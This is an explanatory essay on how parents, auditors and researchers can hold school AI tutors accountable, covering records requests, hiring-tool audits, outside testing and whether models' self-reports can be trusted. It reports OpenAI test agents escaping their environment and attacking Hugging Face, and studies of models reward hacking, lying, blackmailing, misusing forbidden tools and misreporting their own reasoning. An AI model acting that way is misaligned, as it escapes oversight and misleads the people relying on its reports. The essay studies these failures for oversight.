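Suppose a 14-year-old asks the district's AI tutor for help with an essay about a novel whose narrator wants to die. The tutor gives her message a risk score of 0.64. The vendor recently lowered the alert threshold from 0.8 to 0.6, so the safeguarding lead gets an alert. A counsellor calls the student out of class, talks to her and writes a note. Her mother wants to know why this happened.

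| What she asks for | In the US | In the EU |
|---|---|---|
| The messages and replies | Probably, if the district or vendor still keeps them | Yes, as a copy, if anyone still keeps them |
| The alert and its score | The alert very probably, and the score if it is part of the record | Yes, because the score is data about her daughter |
| The counsellor's note | Yes, unless it is a private memory aid that the counsellor has shown to nobody | Usually, with other people's details removed |
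| An explanation of why the tutor sent the alert | No right to one under FERPA | Only if the law treats the alert as an automated decision with serious effects |
| The threshold and system prompt | Perhaps through a public-records request, if the district has them and no trade-secret exemption applies | Not normally, though an authority or court can demand them if the logic is in dispute |
| The share of alerts that are false, for students with and without disability plans | Through a public-records request, if the district has the figures | Not through a request for personal data |

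In the US, the mother would write to the school and ask for all records about her daughter, including the vendor's logs, because staff might otherwise search only the school's own files. If the alert wrongly describes her daughter as suicidal, she can ask the school to correct it. The correction may matter more to the family than the cause of the alert, since the record could follow the student to her next school. But the mother would see a score of 0.64 with nothing to compare it to, and she would not learn that the same message would not have triggered an alert a month earlier.

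In the EU, the mother could request the data on her daughter's behalf, and the school would have to include the data the vendor holds for it. The school would also have to tell her who had received the data and how long it planned to keep them. It would probably argue that the counsellor made the decision, so it did not have to explain the AI tutor's logic. If she could show that staff act on every alert automatically, she could take the dispute to the data protection authority, which could obtain the alert threshold even if the vendor called it a trade secret. A good explanation would then include the fact that the score was just above the threshold and that the vendor had recently changed the threshold.

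She could also ask the AI tutor why it sent the alert, but its answer might be unrelated to the vendor's rules. Her best source may be the safeguarding lead, who could tell her how many alerts arrived that month and how many turned out to be about homework, though no right of access requires the school to count them.

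## Independent auditors and outside researchers

The mother of the flagged student would learn more from an outside expert than from any records request. An expert with test accounts could invent two students, send the tutor hundreds of messages from each, and publish the results for every family whose school uses the tutor. Some outsiders do this work because a company hired them or a law requires an audit. Others, mostly academics, journalists and campaigners, test products without asking the vendor.

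Auditors invited by the company may get to see the system prompt and the logs, but they depend on the company for access and often for pay. Researchers who work without an invitation can usually publish what they like, but they see little more than a customer would and may face legal action.

### Who pays, who chooses and who publishes

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, which can discourage auditors from reporting problems. In 2000, the year before the energy company Enron collapsed, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for other work. A damning audit would have put both fees at risk. The vendor of an AI tutor could likewise hire the firm least likely to ask about the tutor's missed alerts.

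*Frontier AI Auditing*, which is mainly about the companies that train the most capable models, proposes that auditors disclose their financial ties to the company they audit. It also proposes standard terms of engagement, to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and a waiting period for people moving between industry and auditing. Finally, it calls for alternatives to payment by the audited company. For school products, a state could collect a fee from every vendor and assign the auditors itself.

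The auditors would also need oversight, so the paper recommends a non-profit body that could withdraw their accreditation. The body would be modelled on the board that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the Enron scandal.

The paper would give companies a good deal of control over publication. A company could correct factual errors before the report came out but should have no influence over the conclusions. The public would get a summary or a redacted version, while the full report would go to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to a regulator.

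The paper also defines four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how much the auditor had to take on trust. At Level 1, the best of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. Level 2 requires more access to private information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a review of the whole organisation. The paper recommends Level 1 for frontier AI generally and Level 2 soon for the leading developers. At Level 4, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do a Level 3 or 4 audit in practice.

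A label like this would help a district even if no school vendor ever went beyond Level 1. An auditor who tested the tutor's alerts and one who read the vendor's test report might both write "alerts work as described", and the district could tell from the level which kind of check was done. Several of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that test AI systems or promote auditing, and those organisations would probably gain from such a scheme.

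### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 has required audits of some hiring and promotion tools since July 2023. It covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. An employer may use one only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

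The auditor mostly compares selection rates. For each sex and each racial or ethnic group, the auditor divides the share of candidates the tool selects by the share for the group with the highest selection rate. If a tool advances 30 percent of women and 40 percent of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor one and keep using the tool. The law also leaves out disability, so a school version copied from it would not help the district find out whether students with disability plans get more false alerts.

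The city's rules disqualify anyone who helped build, sell or use the tool, or who has a financial interest in the employer or vendor. The employer or vendor still picks the auditor and pays the fee.

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. This does not prove that the other employers broke the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its tool assists "substantially" enough to count. Outsiders cannot distinguish an employer that decided it was exempt from one that ignored the law, since neither publishes anything. The researchers call this "null compliance". Employers also have a reason not to publish, because a ratio of 0.75 could help a rejected candidate who sues.

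The city did little to check which employers were complying with the audit requirement. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office also audited student data in the city's schools, reported that the responsible department had received only two complaints in about two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. Relying on complaints was likely to fail because rejected candidates rarely know that a tool was involved or that an audit should exist.

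A law for schools could avoid both problems by listing the kinds of product that need an audit, such as tools that grade students or send alerts about them. It could also require every vendor of such a product to file either an audit or a reason for not having one in a single public register, so that anyone could count the missing audits.

### California's approach

California's AB 1405, as Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced it in 2025, required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out the audits it covers, and gave the public a way to report an auditor's misconduct. A district could look up an auditor before trusting its report, although enrolment would not show that the auditor was competent.

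Under the original version of SB 813, from State Senator Jerry McNerney, the state attorney general would approve private organisations to certify AI companies' precautions, and could withdraw approval from one that lost its independence. A certified company would gain some legal protection if sued over an injury or property damage. Legislators have since amended both bills, so anyone relying on them needs the current text.

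Legal protection is a stronger incentive than good publicity, and it might attract vendors that would not otherwise volunteer for an audit. It also makes a lenient certifier more valuable to them. If three organisations compete for a vendor's business and their certificates give the same protection in court, the vendor has a strong reason to choose the most lenient. The scheme's success would depend on how closely the attorney general watched the certifiers, and on whether a parent could still win a case after a certified AI tutor missed a child's disclosure.

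### Six days at OpenAI

Where no law requires an audit, the company sets the terms. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, but Goyal and colleagues point out that it defines these too narrowly to cover the attack. OpenAI let outsiders investigate, but it chose them. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI turned to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

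*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) publishes the terms in detail. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

The investigation was originally planned for two days. On that first visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. In their draft report, they raised questions about how OpenAI had put the data together, and OpenAI invited them back. They noted in a second draft that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back again and gave them a much fuller set. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts and revised their report substantially. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting them back and providing more data,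 but if the investigation had ended on the second day, it would have relied on transcripts the company had selected.

Both sides had agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test's design contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last one. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate. A customer deciding whether to keep using OpenAI's products would probably care most about these excluded questions.

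METR had already described what a thorough investigation of such an incident would need, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The investigators got part of what METR described.

| What METR says investigators need | What they had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| To run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | No access to the main model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and closed to its own researchers too |
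| Complete transcripts, or the environments to reconstruct events | Transcripts covering a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on their main message board, by the investigators' estimate |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Automated searches of the training data for similar incidents | Nothing, since training was outside the agreed scope |

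OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the general scope and terms of the investigation. The investigators stated on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. This is useful because readers learn whether the cuts matter without learning what was cut. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version and had the investigators paraphrase others. It also commented on the report's emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response.

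METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, to analyse the transcripts. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues write that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected "judgment calls" in drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. Few auditors admit to this kind of pressure. Even an auditor that takes no fee is not independent of a company that can deny it access next time.

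A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the restrictions and asked for access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air crashes. The comparison is a good one because the board gets its powers from law, so an airline cannot choose the investigators, negotiate the questions or edit the findings. If the district's tutor failed to pass on a child's disclosure and the child came to harm, a body with similar powers could investigate.

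### Evaluators inside the company

A few days is a short time to audit a complicated system. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to doing so, and the news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. Evaluators who stay for months can watch the company make decisions and have time to find out which records exist, which an auditor on a two-day visit may never learn.

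Goyal and colleagues see a choice between a few embedded evaluators with deep access and many outside auditors with more independence but less access. Embedded evaluators work alongside the staff they assess and need the company's permission to keep working there, so they may soften what they write without noticing. A contract could reduce this pressure by fixing the evaluators' term in advance and stating which findings they may publish without the company's consent.

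Companies also have a legitimate worry that an evaluator could leak what it sees. METR (2026) disclosed that in March a researcher's home-made app silently stopped checking logins, and an attacker stole a key to METR's account for publicly available models. The researcher had no access to sensitive data. Elsewhere in its disclosures, METR says that some sensitive model outputs had been accessible in principle, although it believes no attacker reached them. This risk is a reason to let evaluators work on the company's premises, where the data can stay. That would make sense for a large developer. A tutoring company with fifteen employees could hardly house a permanent evaluator, so an annual visit on behalf of all its customers would be more realistic.

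### Georgetown's tests of special-education tools

Researchers who do not ask permission avoid most of these pressures but struggle to get access. *From Chalkboards to Algorithms* (Smith, Obinna and colleagues, 2025), a Georgetown University study, covers eight companies whose products Colorado schools use, two from each of four areas: student safety, feedback on work, prediction of students' progress, and special education. Several products required a paid subscription or an account for verified school staff. The team could use only the two special-education tools and judged the other six from public documents and demonstrations.

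MagicSchool and Playground IEP are tools that draft disability plans. The team generated 200 plans from 20 prompts, each describing a student with a different disability. It kept the description of the disability and behaviour the same and varied the student's gender, race, school level and religion. Two reviewers coded the wording and recommendations, agreeing 87 percent of the time.

MagicSchool's plans were less individual than such plans are meant to be. Between 87 and 90 percent of them, depending on the type of disability, included a target of 80 percent success, although the prompts didn't specify one. The tool may have learned this from teachers, who often use the same target, a habit that specialists already criticise. Some plans also differed by gender. For the same description of dyslexia, a girl was to use graphic organisers to plan paragraphs, while a boy was to read aloud with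 90 percent accuracy.

Playground IEP had almost the opposite fault. The team entered the same prompt about a ten-year-old Jewish student with ADHD three times. One plan offered make-up work for religious holidays without academic penalty, another offered accommodations only if they did not affect the student's academic responsibilities, and the third offered none and suggested that the student join a religious discussion group. When the team submitted an empty prompt, the tool assumed a fifth-grade student who needed help with self-regulation and wrote a goal instead of asking for details.

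The team found no consistent pattern by race or religion in Playground's plans. For social science goals, however, plans for girls focused less on the disability and more on women's historical contributions.

Identical prompts can produce different plans, which makes the comparisons by gender harder to interpret. If a tool gives three different plans for one student, a difference between one girl's plan and one boy's could be chance. The study's demographic categories allow 72 combinations for each disability, but its 200 plans average only about ten per disability. The team reports differences in "some" plans without giving a rate. A stronger test would run each prompt perhaps fifty times for girls and fifty for boys, and compare the averages. This problem does not affect the findings about default targets and empty prompts, which concern the tool's behaviour whoever the student is.

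Smith and colleagues found that MagicSchool warned teachers to check for bias only the first time they opened the tool, and that Playground's plans carried no such warning. A school that used either tool could check both findings in an afternoon.

### Posing as children

Another study tested MagicSchool from the student's side. *A child rights audit of GenAI in EdTech* (Atabey, Sylwander and Livingstone, 2025) examined five products that British children use for learning: MagicSchool, Grammarly, Microsoft Copilot, the chatbot service Character.AI, and Mind's Eye, an art tool for people with disabilities. The researchers work in a joint centre of the London School of Economics and the 5Rights Foundation, a children's rights group.

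The researchers opened accounts as children would, including one for a 12-year-old on MagicSchool, and compared each product's behaviour with its maker's promises. They used Ghostery, a browser tool, to see which advertising and analytics companies had trackers on the page. They ran the tracking tests between December 2024 and February 2025 and repeated them in August.

MagicSchool's student accounts had advertising and analytics cookies on by default, contrary to the company's privacy policy. In February 2025 its support chatbot told a child that their conversation was "private", although schools can read these chats. When a researcher posing as a British child wrote about suicidal thoughts, the chatbot gave American emergency contacts. In a later test it refused to engage until the "child" had tried several times, and gave British numbers only after a correction. It sent no alert to the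 teacher. Grammarly did much better on the same kind of message, giving British emergency numbers and advising the child to speak to a trusted adult, but it kept tracking a user who had opted out.

At the time, MagicSchool was advertising a 93 percent privacy rating from the non-profit Common Sense Media and a certificate from 1EdTech, whose reviewers compare written policies with a checklist. A school could not have learned from either what happened when a child opened the page. Common Sense Media also tested products itself, and in August 2025 it rated AI teaching assistants, including MagicSchool's, a moderate risk where schools use them without training and oversight (Common Sense Media, 2025).

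LSE's *Classroom AI apps expose children to porn site trackers* (2025) led with the most widely repeated finding, a connection to adult websites, which deserves more caution. The researchers found the connection by clicking through Ghostery's entry for Intercom, one of the companies tracking the MagicSchool page. This is evidence of a commercial link between companies, but it doesn't show that a particular child's data reached an erotic website. Atabey and colleagues acknowledge that Ghostery gives limited visibility and that they could not see where the data went.

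LSE also announced that none of the five products complied with UK data protection rules. This is the researchers' legal judgement, not a regulator's ruling. MediaLaws' *(Un)fairness by design* describes a follow-up that tests the same products against the 15 standards of the UK's code for online services that children are likely to use.

Outside researchers can have interests too. 5Rights paid for the audit, and the press release came out a week before the House of Lords was due to debate amendments on school technology, some of them in the name of 5Rights' honorary president. The funding and timing are a better reason to examine the headlines than to doubt the transcripts, because they don't change what the chatbot wrote to a child who mentioned suicide, and anyone with an account could have repeated the test. 5Rights Foundation's *Better EdTech Futures* reports that the Scottish Government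 used the audit as one of only four pieces of evidence in its assessment of how AI in schools affects children's rights.

Researchers can test far more than five products for tracking. LeVasseur (2026) told Vermont's legislature that her organisation had scored 1,357 apps used by American schools, most of them unrelated to AI, and had collected their network traffic. It labelled 78 percent "Do Not Use". A label given to most apps is little help to a school choosing between two of them, but the traffic records could show which one sends less data to advertisers.

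### The legal risk to testers

Testing without permission can break a product's terms of service, which may forbid false details at sign-up, automated queries, or attempts to work out how the product operates. The vendor can close the account and end the study, and can also sue for breach of contract.

For years American researchers also feared prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking. One group wanted to test job websites for discrimination using invented profiles. In their case, *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court in Washington, D.C., concluded that breaking a website's terms would not by itself be a crime under the Act, but the ruling did not address lawsuits from companies.

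Proctorio sells software that watches students during online exams. Erik Johnson, a student at Miami University in Ohio, looked at code that the software had put on his own computer and posted extracts on Twitter to support his criticisms. Proctorio used copyright complaints to get the posts taken down. Johnson sued the company in 2021 with help from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, and the two sides settled in 2022.

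In 2020 Ian Linkletter, a learning technology specialist at the University of British Columbia, posted links to Proctorio's unlisted YouTube training videos to show how its software flagged students' behaviour. He had not tested the software. Proctorio sued him for copyright infringement and breach of confidence, and obtained an order restricting what he could share. Linkletter asked the court to dismiss the case under a provincial law that protects speech on matters of public interest. A judge refused in 2022, and the province's Court of Appeal upheld the refusal in *Linkletter v. Proctorio* (2023), so the case could continue more than two years after he posted the links.

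A teacher who notices that an AI tutor marks down English learners is unlikely to publish the evidence if doing so could lead to years of litigation, even though the courts did not rule that criticising exam software is unlawful. Companies are still entitled to protect truly confidential material.

### Safe harbours, flaw reports and vetted access

A safe harbour is a promise, from a company or in law, not to punish people who test in good faith. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asks AI companies for two such promises: a legal one not to sue researchers who follow agreed rules, and a technical one not to suspend their accounts. The technical promise matters because a test for dangerous replies looks much like misuse. A researcher who plans to send an AI tutor 200 invented messages about self-harm could lose the account by the tenth.

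*Frontier AI Auditing* would protect only researchers who follow established good practice, because anyone caught misusing a product could claim to be a researcher. It would also avoid leaving victims with nobody to hold liable. For school products, the rules could require testers to use invented students, to stop if they come across a real child's data, and to tell the vendor about urgent dangers before publishing. The rules should also set a deadline after which researchers may publish even if the vendor has not fixed the fault, so that a vendor cannot delay the findings indefinitely by promising a repair.

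Researchers also need somewhere to send what they find. Software companies have long accepted reports of security holes, but a tutor that gives a British child an American helpline number has a different kind of flaw. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, proposes a standard report for flaws of every kind, company programmes to receive the reports, and a central body to pass them on to everyone affected. The central body would help schools most, because if the fault lay in the developer's model, other tutors built on the same model might share it, and their vendors would have no other way of hearing about it. The LSE researchers found problems with MagicSchool's crisis advice in February 2025 and again in July. A duty to respond to reports would give a vendor a deadline for fixing such a fault and give schools a way to learn about it.

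Researchers would still need a right of access to see the logs. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act provides one for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A researcher applies to a national regulator and must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work, be able to keep the data secure, and publish the results free of charge. If the regulator approves the application, the platform must supply data for research into serious risks that these services pose to society. The platform can ask for changes to the request if it does not have the data, or if access would endanger security or trade secrets, but the regulator decides.

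Hardly any school product would reach the Act's threshold of 45 million users, and the Act was not written for AI tutors, so education would need its own version. The threshold could depend on the number of students, or on whether the product sends alerts about them. The other arrangements leave open who chooses the researchers. Under the Act a regulator does, so the company cannot reward a friendly researcher with more data.

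An approved team could compare the false alarms from the district's tutor for students with and without disability plans. The comparison could cover every district the vendor serves if those districts shared their lists of plans and their staff's follow-up notes.

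## Whether the system's account of itself can be trusted

A student can ask the tutor how it works, while outside researchers need test accounts, records or a regulator's approval to find out. She could type "Can my teacher read this?" or "Why did you mark this wrong?" in her own language, when the answer matters to her, and get a reply in seconds. Asking is free and open to every student with an account.

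The MagicSchool chatbot's false promise of privacy was good evidence of a fault in the product, but only to researchers who already knew that schools can read the chats. A student who has nothing to check the promise against has to decide whether to believe it.

A self-report is what an AI system says about its own instructions, reasons or behaviour. It comes from the same model that writes the hints and feedback, so, like them, it can be fluent and still wrong. Its trustworthiness depends first on whether the model had the information it was asked for.

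### Five questions for the tutor

- **Which model are you?** A language model cannot read a label off its own weights. It answers from what its training taught it about its name, or from the name in the system prompt.
- **What are your instructions?** The model receives the system prompt as text, so it could repeat it. It does not receive the filter settings or alert rules if the vendor's code applies them separately.
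- **Is anyone storing or reading this?** Other software usually decides this, and the model has only what somebody wrote about it in the prompt.
- **Why did you give that answer?** The causes lie in the model's own computation, but the explanation is a new piece of writing, and nothing guarantees that it matches them.
- **What would you do in another situation?** The model has no record of its conversations with other students unless somebody supplies one, so it has to predict.

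### The model's name and instructions

A vendor can give an AI tutor its own name and personality. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 to set out how its Claude models should behave, allows this but says Claude should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know, even while playing another character. A student who asks a tutor built on Claude whether she is talking to a person should therefore get a true answer. She has less reason to rely on what the tutor tells her about which company trained it.

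Researchers disagree about whether models can even recognise their own writing. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) cites two studies in which models did so more often than chance and one, covering ten models, in which they rarely did. It also cites evidence that separate programs can identify with high accuracy which model wrote a text. An outsider with a collection of the tutor's replies may therefore be better able than the tutor itself to identify the model that wrote them.

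The question about instructions is different because the model has the instructions in its input. Developers publish rules on how their models should treat such instructions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) puts OpenAI's own instructions before the vendor's, and the vendor's before the user's. (This is the October 2025 version, and UCSF's *OpenAI Policies & Instructions* links to one from that December.) An early version used a maths tutor for a 14- or 15-year-old as an example of a product in which the vendor's instructions should override the student's if they conflict.

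Under the *Model Spec*, a model should be explicit when it cannot follow an instruction, subject to a separate rule headed "Do not reveal privileged information". Anthropic tells Claude to assume that users may not be able to see the vendor's instructions, and to follow unusual instructions if they plausibly have a legitimate business reason. Whatever the vendor has written, Claude should by default be willing to tell users what it can't help with, "even if it can’t say why". It should also never deceive them in ways that could cause real harm or that they would object to.

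Under Anthropic's defaults, an AI tutor may decline to give the reasons for a restriction, but a claim that it has no instructions would be hard to justify. A refusal to discuss the prompt is therefore ordinary behaviour and not a sign that the vendor is hiding something bad. A denial should be rare, but a student can't rule one out, because both companies acknowledge that their models do not always behave as the published rules intend, and Anthropic's rules do not fully cover some of its specialised models.

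OpenAI commits to being transparent about the important rules behind its models' behaviour in its own consumer products. It encourages vendors, and organisations that run their own ChatGPT subscriptions, to do the same but does not require it. A student might therefore get a franker answer about those rules from ChatGPT at home than from a school product built on the same model.

A model can sometimes recite its instructions accurately. Late in 2025, Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values that was not in its system prompt but had been part of its training. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) reports that Amanda Askell of Anthropic quickly confirmed that the document was real, and that the company later published the full text. Until Askell confirmed it, outsiders could not be sure whether the document was real or a plausible invention. If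 the tutor recited its system prompt to a student, the district could check the text against the vendor's copy, provided that its contract gave it the right to see one.

### Who can read the conversation

If the student asks "Is this private?" and the tutor replies that it is, the tutor may be wrong. The model only takes in text and sends text back. The vendor's own code handles the logs and alerts, and it may have emailed the safeguarding lead before the model replied. OpenAI says more generally that, in products other companies build on its models, the model cannot determine whether there is a user separate from the vendor, or how its messages relate to what that user sees.

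The tutor can answer correctly if the vendor put a true statement about storage in the system prompt, but only as long as somebody keeps that statement up to date. If the vendor starts keeping logs for 24 months instead of 28 days and nobody edits the prompt, the tutor will still tell students 28 days.

The same problem affects the flagged student from the earlier example. If she asked the tutor whether it had reported her, "no" might be a natural continuation of the conversation, even though an alert had gone out a minute earlier.

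In some products, the model can send the alert itself by calling another program. The conversation then includes a record of the call, which the model can report, but the model still can't tell whether staff opened the email. It may also lose access to the record in a very long conversation. OpenAI explains that ChatGPT cuts long conversations down to the newest and most relevant parts, and that users may not realise which parts the model can still see.

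An AI tutor's wrong answer about who can read a student's messages can do more harm than a wrong answer about the model's name. A student who believes that nobody can read her messages may disclose something she would not have told a teacher. It would be safer for the school to display a fixed notice, written by someone who has checked the settings, and for the vendor to have the tutor refer students to it instead of composing an answer.

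### Predicting its own behaviour

A school district choosing an AI tutor might ask it, "If a student kept insisting, would you give her the answer?" If the reply were reliable, it could replace hundreds of test conversations.

Blandfort and Pawar tested how well models predict themselves. They used nine evaluations, covering:

- demographic bias in decisions such as loans and parole
- misuse of a forbidden tool under pressure
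- knowledge of academic subjects
- sycophancy, which here meant dropping a correct answer when the user insisted on another
- reward hacking, which meant choosing an answer the model believed was wrong because it earned more points
- breaking an airline's rules while acting as its customer service agent
- passing the airline's customers to a human
- lying under pressure
- blackmail, leaking and similar acts in fictional companies.

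The researchers ran these evaluations on six small or medium-sized models and three more capable ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). They tested the three more capable models with step-by-step reasoning both on and off, which made twelve entries in all. Each evaluation covered a range of situations. For sycophancy, each situation was an academic subject, and the researchers measured how often the model dropped correct answers in that subject. They then asked the model, in effect, "Out of 100 situations like this, in how many would you do it?" and compared its predictions with the measured rates.

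The study's main score is a correlation, which shows whether predictions rise and fall with the real rates. Suppose a tutor gives away the answer in 10 percent of conversations about algebra, 30 percent about geometry and 50 percent about fractions. If the tutor predicted rates of 5, 15 and 25 percent, the correlation would be a perfect 1 because the pattern is right, even though every figure is half the real rate. If it predicted 20 percent for all three, the study would score it 0. A negative score means the predictions tended to fall as the real rates rose.

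| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, given a description of the situation | +0.04 |
| Its answer about "capable AI agents in general", given the same description | +0.16 |
| Its answer about itself, given its own measured record in other situations | +0.19 |
| Another model's answer about it, given the same record | +0.28 |
| Its answer about itself, given the exact test items | +0.24 |
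| Its answer about AI agents in general, given the exact test items | +0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the exact test items | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, without asking anyone | +0.53 |

A correlation of +0.04 means that the models' answers contained almost no information about where they would misbehave more. Squaring a correlation gives roughly the share of the variation it accounts for, so +0.24 corresponds to about 6 percent and +0.53 to about 28 percent. Even a perfect predictor would have scored below 1, because the measured rates contain some chance variation. Allowing for that, predictions from the exact items typically reached about a quarter of the attainable score, and predictions from other models' behaviour reached about two thirds.

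The models did about as well when the question wasn't about them as when it was. Their answers also fitted other models' behaviour almost as well as their own (+0.25 against +0.27). Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the models were drawing on a general picture of how AI assistants behave, probably learned from text about AI assistants. Without these comparisons, +0.24 might have looked like modest self-knowledge.

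If all models behaved alike, a model would have nothing individual to know about itself. That was nearly the case on the test of academic knowledge, where models found the same subjects hard. On the airline's rules, however, the models differed so much that other models' behaviour was no guide to a given model's own (−0.09). The models' descriptions of themselves were no use either (+0.01), and using the exact items raised the figure only to +0.11.

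The models also predicted better results for themselves than for AI agents in general. Their predictions for themselves were 15 percentage points lower on the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, and higher on academic knowledge, where a high score is good. The researchers added this comparison after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the tests they had planned. However, they had correctly predicted in advance that self-reports would be too low. On misuse of forbidden tools, the average prediction was 42 points below the real rate.

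More capable models were not detectably better at describing themselves, although the estimates are too uncertain to rule out a small improvement. When a model was given the exact items, its answers about itself helped predict its behaviour slightly better than other models' behaviour alone could, mostly for bias and sycophancy. That gain could come from self-knowledge or from reading the items well.

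The study has limits for a school because it tested models rather than finished products with a vendor's prompt and filters, and none of the evaluations involved teaching. Each correlation for a single model on a single evaluation is based on only 7 to 33 situations. The models may also have behaved unusually well if they detected that they were being tested.

Asking a model which of two situations would more often lead it to misbehave worked better than asking for a rate (+0.22 against +0.04), so a district that has to ask should ask for comparisons. The researchers then had a program invent new scenarios from each description and watched what the model did in them, but this also predicted the measured rates poorly (+0.14). This is another reason for the district to model its 200 invented disclosures closely on what students write.

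### Predicting the effect of a change

A parent might ask the system a narrower question, such as "Would you have given my son the same feedback if you hadn't known about his disability plan?" Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) tested questions of this kind in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*. They ran a model several times on a prompt and on an edited version to see whether its usual answer changed. Then they showed the model both versions and asked whether the edit would change its answer.

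In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both correctly answered 623 to a school maths problem. When the researchers added a short misleading statement to the prompt, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten trials and Gemini did so in all ten. Both models answered no when asked whether the edited prompt would change their answer.

The benchmark has nine such tasks, using problems in mathematics, coding, safety and fairness. Others ask the model how likely it is to answer correctly, or how often a certain feature will appear in its output. Claude Opus 4.7 estimated a 92 percent chance that its code for one problem would use certain standard functions, but it used one of them in only one of five attempts.

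High scores on these tasks can be misleading. If an edit changes a model's answer in only 5 percent of cases, the model can be right 95 percent of the time by always predicting that it won't. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of the best fixed guess, so 0 means that the model did no better than that guess, and perfect answers would approach 1. The best of 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1, averaged +0.147. That is a small improvement over the fixed guess, but a parent who asked about the disability plan would still learn more from two test accounts that differ only in that plan.

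The researchers then tried to train the skill. They had three smaller open models, from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS families, answer questions about their own behaviour and rewarded answers that matched what the models had done. The training material came from about 100 datasets and excluded the four used in the benchmark. Training on all the tasks together improved the average score of all three models. Training on a single task often helped with others, but unevenly. A harder version, built from long conversations with simulated users, improved two of the models and made the third worse.

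It is unclear whether the improvement came from self-knowledge. A Qwen model trained this way could predict a Llama model's behaviour better than the Llama model could. But in a pairing of Qwen and GPT-OSS, each model had an advantage in predicting itself. This may not matter much to a school, because a correct warning that a change will alter the feedback is useful wherever it comes from. It matters more if a vendor claims that its trained tutor can observe its own internal workings.

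Training can also change the behaviour that the model is learning to describe. When Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behaviour, the predictions improved for the behaviours covered, but the behaviour shifted, so the models were partly describing their former selves. Zeng and colleagues checked for this by measuring behaviour again during training, and it made no significant difference to their results. The two studies trained for different things, so both findings could hold. (Training a model to admit when it has broken an instruction is a related idea with its own evidence.)

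### The reasons it gives

Teachers and students will probably ask for reasons more than for anything else. An AI tutor might reply that it took off marks because the second paragraph lacked evidence. This can be good feedback, because the student can read the paragraph and judge whether it needs more evidence. But reading the paragraph doesn't show whether the missing evidence is what lowered the mark.

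A student may see up to three kinds of text that look like reasons. The first is the chain of thought, the steps that many models write out before they answer. The second is a summary of those steps. For some of its models, OpenAI hides the chain of thought from users and vendors and shows at most a summary, partly because the raw text may contain content that breaks its rules and partly for competitive reasons. The third is an explanation that the model writes afterwards, when somebody asks, and it is often the only kind available in a school product.

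Doubts about AI systems' accounts of themselves go back several years. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes a 2023 experiment in which the correct answer always came first in the prompt's examples. The models began to favour the first option, but generally gave other reasons when asked to explain their choices. In a 2025 experiment, researchers planted hints about the answer in the prompt. The models used the hints but acknowledged this in only a minority of their chains of thought. In well-known psychology experiments from the 1970s, people also confidently gave reasons for choices that demonstrably had other causes.

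Those experiments used older models, but newer ones make similar mistakes. Zeng and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 a problem about how many hours two people need to finish a jigsaw puzzle, and added an instruction to give a smaller number than the calculation suggested. The model ignored the instruction in all five attempts and gave the correct answer, one hour. When they asked which part of the prompt would change its answer most if removed, it chose the instruction it had ignored. Removing that instruction changed none of the five answers, while removing the request for hours changed all of them, usually to 60.

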